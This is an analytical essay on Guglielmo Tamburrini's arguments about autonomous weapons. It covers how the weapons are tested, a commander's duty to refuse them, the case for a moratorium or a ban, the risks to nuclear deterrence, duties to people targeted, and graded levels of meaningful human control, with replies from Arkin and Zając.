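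A critic might object that the robots expose civilians to a new danger they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing the civilians to villagers in a valley that floods. A dam upstream might collapse, but the villagers still benefit if it lowers their total risk of drowning. Similarly, without the robots, civilians in a war zone would face attack by human soldiers rather than peace.

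This is a good answer to critics who demand perfection, but Tamburrini does not demand it. It is still unclear whether anyone can show that a weapon matches a competent soldier. Simpson and Müller themselves call it "a deep and difficult question" which of the two risks is likely to be greater, and note that Arkin and Sharkey give opposite estimates. Nobody has a reliable figure for r₁, since even the survey of troops in Iraq did not measure unlawful attacks, and r₂ depends on the tricks the enemy uses.

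The comparison with bridges fails here too, because an enemy, unlike a river, searches for a classifier's weakest point. Under Simpson and Müller's scheme, there may be nobody to blame when a system fails outside the conditions its builders had to prepare for. Deception is normal in war, so if a weapon's specification left it out, the designers would escape blame for failures they should expect.

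An army could learn more by running the software alongside soldiers on real operations, giving it no control over weapons, and recording whom it would have attacked. Investigators could later try to establish who those people were. These trials would be closer to the conditions of use, although an enemy would have little reason to deceive a machine that could not fire.

### The commander's duty to refuse

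Tamburrini concludes that no commander should agree to use an autonomous weapon without tests that allow a realistic judgement of how it will cope with unexpected events. Even without a treaty or a moratorium, commanders have a moral obligation to make sure, within reason, that their orders respect distinction and proportionality, and they must answer for activating a weapon that carries a significant risk of breaking those rules.

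Tamburrini's argument does not require him to prove that the weapons are unreliable, because a commander who does not know the risk already has reason enough to refuse them. *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate* supports him on this point, although it argues that advocates of a ban have not yet made their case. It holds that those who would permit the weapons must prove that they comply with the laws of war, while those who would prohibit them must prove any other grounds for a ban.

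Refusing to use an autonomous weapon can also endanger civilians. A commander who leaves an autonomous drone on the ground may order an artillery barrage instead, and shells cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. But the commander knows roughly how widely the shells will scatter and can use that to judge whether to fire. Tamburrini's argument is strongest when a more predictable option is available, and weaker when every alternative would clearly put more civilians at risk.

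He also does not say how many trials would be adequate or what level of risk counts as significant. Simpson and Müller's two conditions could fill part of that gap, because they specify what the tests should compare. The standard would still need a margin for deceptions that the testers had not tried.

In 2018 Tamburrini wrote that commanders must systematically refuse to deploy weapons that no human operator controls, as long as the present limits of AI and robotics persist. This goes further than his argument does. Taken literally, it would cover Iron Dome, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider autonomous in practice because its operators have only a fraction of a second to veto an interception. Yet both accept full autonomy for some defensive systems of this kind, and Amoroso and colleagues value them for protecting inhabited areas by reacting faster than humans can. The reasoning about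 tests supports a narrower duty to refuse a weapon when its trials do not match the conditions in which it would be used. An enemy can also send decoys against a rocket-defence system, but wasting an interceptor is a much smaller failure than attacking a person who has surrendered.

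## Whether law-abiding autonomous weapons should still be banned

Arkin and Tamburrini both support a moratorium on autonomous weapons until an army can show that its weapons respect the laws of war as well as good soldiers do. Given that evidence, Arkin would lift the moratorium. Tamburrini accepts that his own case for a moratorium would then lapse too, but he would still want a lasting ban.

### What earlier bans prohibited

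Tamburrini compares the proposed ban with earlier treaties. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so the explosion only adds suffering. The conventions on biological weapons (in force since 1975) and chemical weapons (1997) also outlawed making and stockpiling them. Scientists helped negotiate those treaties and still inspect laboratories and factories.

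These precedents fit a moratorium better than a ban. An explosive bullet causes needless suffering when it works as intended, but a law-abiding robot is assumed not to. Tamburrini likens the reasons behind the treaties to the reasons for a moratorium, and bases the case for a ban on how autonomous weapons would change war as a whole.

Inspection would also be harder. An inspector can test a factory for nerve agent, but the SGR-A1 sentry gun becomes autonomous when someone changes its operating mode. A state could show inspectors a supervised gun and switch it over after they left.

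### Consequences beyond the battlefield

Arkin argued against a ban in the December 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, where Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch argued for one. Tamburrini summarises Arkin's argument as being that weapons that had passed the tests would spare soldiers on both sides as well as civilians, so a ban would lead to more deaths.

In his chapter for Farruggia's volume, Tamburrini agrees that nobody should underestimate the moral weight of those lives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes should decide the matter. But he objects that Arkin considers only battlefield results and assumes that everything else stays equal, an approach he calls narrow consequentialism. Wide consequentialism also counts the effects on peace, arms races and deterrence.

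A simple calculation, not taken from Arkin or Tamburrini, illustrates how much depends on that assumption. If the weapons cut the deaths in each war by a fraction *s* but raise the number of wars, all of similar size, by a fraction *w*, total deaths are multiplied by (1 − *s*)(1 + *w*), so they fall only if *w* is smaller than *s*/(1 − *s*). If the weapons prevent a fifth of the deaths in each war, a quarter more wars would cancel the gain, and if they prevent half, twice as many wars would cancel it.

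The main reason to expect more wars comes from Noel Sharkey, who argues that governments go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to 2013, when the US and British governments gave up plans to attack Assad's forces in Syria, apparently because voters and legislators disapproved. But those governments were planning long-range strikes that put few of their own troops at risk, so fear of casualties can explain only part of the opposition. Remotely piloted drones already keep their crews out of danger, and it is unclear how much autonomous weapons would further reduce political opposition to war.

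Maciek Zając, a philosopher who opposes a universal ban, raises another difficulty in *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate*. He argues that governments that worry about casualties also have other reasons for restraint, while those that do not would behave as before. He adds that the number of wars may be the wrong measure, because some wars are fought to resist aggression or oppression, and autonomous weapons might help the defenders.

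Amoroso and Tamburrini also make a legal argument from the concern that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war. They acknowledge the objection that the lawfulness of going to war does not depend on the weapons used. But they argue that the United Nations Charter's aim of preserving peace applies to policies as well as to particular wars, and they cite a 1984 General Assembly declaration that states should work to eliminate the threat of war. Such declarations do not bind states as treaties do, so this is a weak basis for calling it unlawful to permit a weapon that complies with the laws of war.

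Proliferation is a more concrete danger. Tamburrini expects autonomous weapons to be fairly cheap and to reach repressive governments and terrorists, who could use their ability to recognise targets for assassinations or ethnic cleansing. A dictator could also rely on robots to fire on his own people when soldiers might refuse. Zając replies that terrorism and oppression are already illegal and that people who ignore existing law would ignore a new treaty. He also sees no causal link between a democracy's advanced weapons and a terrorist's crude ones. That last claim is doubtful. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and states had the Kalashnikov before militias did. A ban on production could reduce the supply of autonomous weapons even if it changed nobody's intentions.

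The gravest danger is that autonomous weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works because neither side can destroy all of the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so an attacker must expect retaliation. Tamburrini imagines swarms of autonomous aircraft that, free of the physical limits of human pilots, could fly at hypersonic speed and destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Each side would then have a reason to strike first. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann argued in the late 1940s for attacking the Soviet Union before it had enough bombs to retaliate.

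An attacker who destroyed every missile on land would still face the missiles on submarines. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also consider unmanned underwater vehicles, which could follow submarines and make them easier to find without harming anyone. They cite a prediction in a 2016 British Pugwash report that such vehicles would undermine the stealth of existing submarines within a decade. The vehicles must be autonomous because radio signals travel badly through salt water.

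A small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefits Arkin expects from autonomous weapons. To use invented figures, if the weapons saved 10,000 lives a year and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an extra risk of one in 10,000 a year would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure the real risk that precisely. The calculation also supports a narrower ban than Tamburrini's, since states could prohibit weapons that threaten nuclear forces and allow other autonomous weapons. Zając, who finds the nuclear argument the strongest of the wider objections, makes the same point.

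Tamburrini therefore shows that Arkin's calculation is incomplete, but not that the full calculation favours a ban. In 2018 he wrote that the harms of deployment far exceed the benefits, but he estimated neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that each of the wider dangers may be enough on its own to justify ruling out a policy that permits these weapons. They also concede that export controls could counter proliferation, that many defensive weapons are not destabilising, and that measures short of a sweeping ban might offset the other dangers.

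### Duties to the people attacked

Deontological reasons, which appeal to duties and rights instead of outcomes, do not depend on these estimates. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone capable of compassion has considered the particular case. In his view, a machine cannot do this, however accurate it is, so every killing it decides on is arbitrary. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argues that a person targeted by a machine cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side, because the decision follows rules that programmers set in advance or that the machine derived from past experience.

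Zając replies that attacking a combatant because he is a combatant is not arbitrary. He also argues that showing mercy to an enemy who is still fighting puts other people in danger. Artillery raises a further difficulty, because a gunner shelling a trench ten kilometres away cannot hear appeals either. Asaro could answer that somebody considered that trench before the gun fired, but an officer who sends a robot against the same trench has arguably considered it too. Asaro's argument is stronger against a robot that searches a wide area for hours and attacks people whom no officer had in mind.

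Compassion also affects the number of deaths. The lawyer Robin Geiss, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, observes that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. A robot that always used the force the law allowed would kill some of those people. Their deaths would occur on the battlefield, so Arkin ought to count them even under his narrow approach. He could reply that engineers can program robots to show restraint.

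The other deontological reason for a ban concerns responsibility. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's invented case, the drone with the falsified failure rate bombs a hospital. The programmer, the manufacturer, the defence secretary and the commander each did something wrong, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any of them with a war crime. They add that a machine's opaque reasoning makes criminal intent or knowledge hard to prove, and that commanders cannot effectively control a weapon that reacts faster than they do.

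This problem would remain even if the weapon passed its test, because a weapon that makes mistakes only as often as good soldiers do still makes some. However, a pilot who bombs a hospital through an honest mistake is not a war criminal either, and a falsified test could cause the same disaster with a human-guided missile. Autonomy creates a new responsibility gap only where a human in the machine's place would have acted with criminal intent or knowledge.

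### Which reasons come first

If a robot attacked only lawful human targets, saved civilians and did not upset the balance of power, its consequences would be a reason to use it, but using it would still be wrong according to Asaro's and Heyns's arguments. Amoroso and Tamburrini resolve such conflicts by holding that no benefit can override the duties of commanders or the rights of potential victims where these apply. Where they do not apply, Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that the use of a weapon should be judged by its consequences.

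An underwater vehicle that follows submarines kills nobody, so the default rule applies and the danger it poses to deterrence counts against it. Iron Dome attacks rockets and is not expected to destabilise anything, so neither rule forbids it. Because Arkin's ideal robot attacks people, the priority rule would forbid it to act without suitable human control, however many lives it saved.

Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the priority rule mainly on legal grounds. They treat the basic principles of humanitarian and human rights law as *jus cogens*, norms that no state may set aside even for a greater good. If killing by machine violates human dignity, an army cannot excuse it by pointing to the lives it saved. But Zając denies that a lawful killing by machine violates dignity at all, and the rank of the norm does not show that it does.

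The priority rule also fits badly with Tamburrini's 2018 chapter, where he calls the wide consequentialist arguments the most convincing for a ban. He probably wrote that chapter before the 2017 article, although it was published later, because he describes a United Nations meeting in April 2016 as still to come. The priority rule was already in his lecture slides of January 2017. His emphasis therefore seems to have moved from consequences towards duties. In his 2023 chapter for Farruggia, he wrote that the wider balance of consequences reinforces the arguments from duty.

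The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since someone can find one argument more persuasive and still believe that another must take priority when they conflict. But Arkin would have to answer them differently. He could answer the earlier argument by showing that arms control would contain the wider dangers. To answer the later one, he would also have to show that lawful killing by his robots wrongs nobody.

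### Who has to prove what

Nobody can measure the wider harms of autonomous weapons, so much depends on who has to prove them. Zając puts the burden on supporters of a ban. He argues that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and that Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea would take a serious risk by giving up a decisive military technology. In his view, the reasons for asking them to do so should be as weighty and as widely accepted as national defence, and should apply to other weapons too.

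He also gives the example of an unmanned fighter that could lawfully attack enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where a crew in long-range combat can leave the fight only by bailing out. Tamburrini noted in 2024 that the technology for this was no longer remote, citing a recent trial in which an AI system flew a fighter.

Zając's argument is stronger against a country giving up the weapons alone than against a treaty. A treaty would bind China as well as Taiwan, and if both sides had autonomous weapons, much of the advantage he describes would cancel out. But the treaty would protect Taiwan only if China complied, and there is little assurance of that if an army can evade the ban by changing a gun's operating mode. Supporters of a ban therefore need a credible inspection method as much as a moral argument.

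Arkin does not appear to have answered Tamburrini by name. His 2015 article, which was paired with an opposing one by Goose, came out before Tamburrini's 2016 Cambridge chapter. In 2019 Arkin wrote a policy roadmap for autonomous weapons with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Amoroso and Tamburrini had cited Russell as a critic of the assumption that all else stays equal, a point on which he and Arkin disagreed. Zając describes the roadmap as an attempt at compromise that attracted little support.

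### From a ban to graded human control

Tamburrini's proposals have become more selective. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human judgement it wanted the law to require over attacks. Many campaigners and states adopted the phrase, partly because it avoided the dispute over which weapons count as autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt Sharkey's five-level scale of human control and match the level to the weapon.

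| Level | Who decides | Weapons assigned to this level in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | None |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | None |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Border sentry guns |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has time to veto | Brimstone and similar missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Iron Dome, within areas that officers have set |

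The sentry gun belongs at level 3 because a guarded border leaves time for a person to decide. Brimstone's operators would have to judge the area and the likely targets before launch, and be able to cancel the attack before impact. The second condition is hard to meet because a missile designed to be independent after launch would need a working link to its operator, which an enemy could jam.

In *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2020), Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons. They argue that confining a weapon to a set area and period is not enough, because civilians may enter the area while a munition such as the Israeli Harpy NG circles for hours. Giving an operator only a veto is not enough either, because people trust machines too readily and faster weapons leave them less time to object. But they accept the criticism that denying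 weapons all autonomy in choosing and attacking targets goes too far, since it would rule out defences against incoming missiles.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons for human control: to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, to ensure that someone can answer for violations, and to keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. Better machines would have less need for a person to catch their errors. If operators vetoed more correct decisions than wrong ones, supervision could even lead to more deaths. The other two reasons don't depend on accuracy, so a robot that passed Arkin's tests would still need a person to approve or supervise its attacks on people.

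By 2024 Tamburrini was discussing the Red Cross plan to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and he noted that such plans had much wider support than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The plan would prohibit weapons that target people, chiefly to protect human dignity, and weapons whose effects people cannot predict, understand and explain. Operators of the remaining weapons would have to be able to intervene in time and switch them off.

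The plan's two prohibitions do not address the arguments about consequences that Tamburrini once found most convincing. The Red Cross rules could permit a predictable underwater vehicle that attacked only military objects under effective supervision, even if it threatened the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. The default rule of 2017 would still give states grounds to prohibit it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the main result by 2020 was a set of 11 non-binding guiding principles, and Zając wrote in 2024 that a decade of debate had produced no new treaty. A treaty on the Red Cross model would forbid Arkin's robots to target people even if they passed every test, whereas one that required only compliance with the laws of war would allow it.
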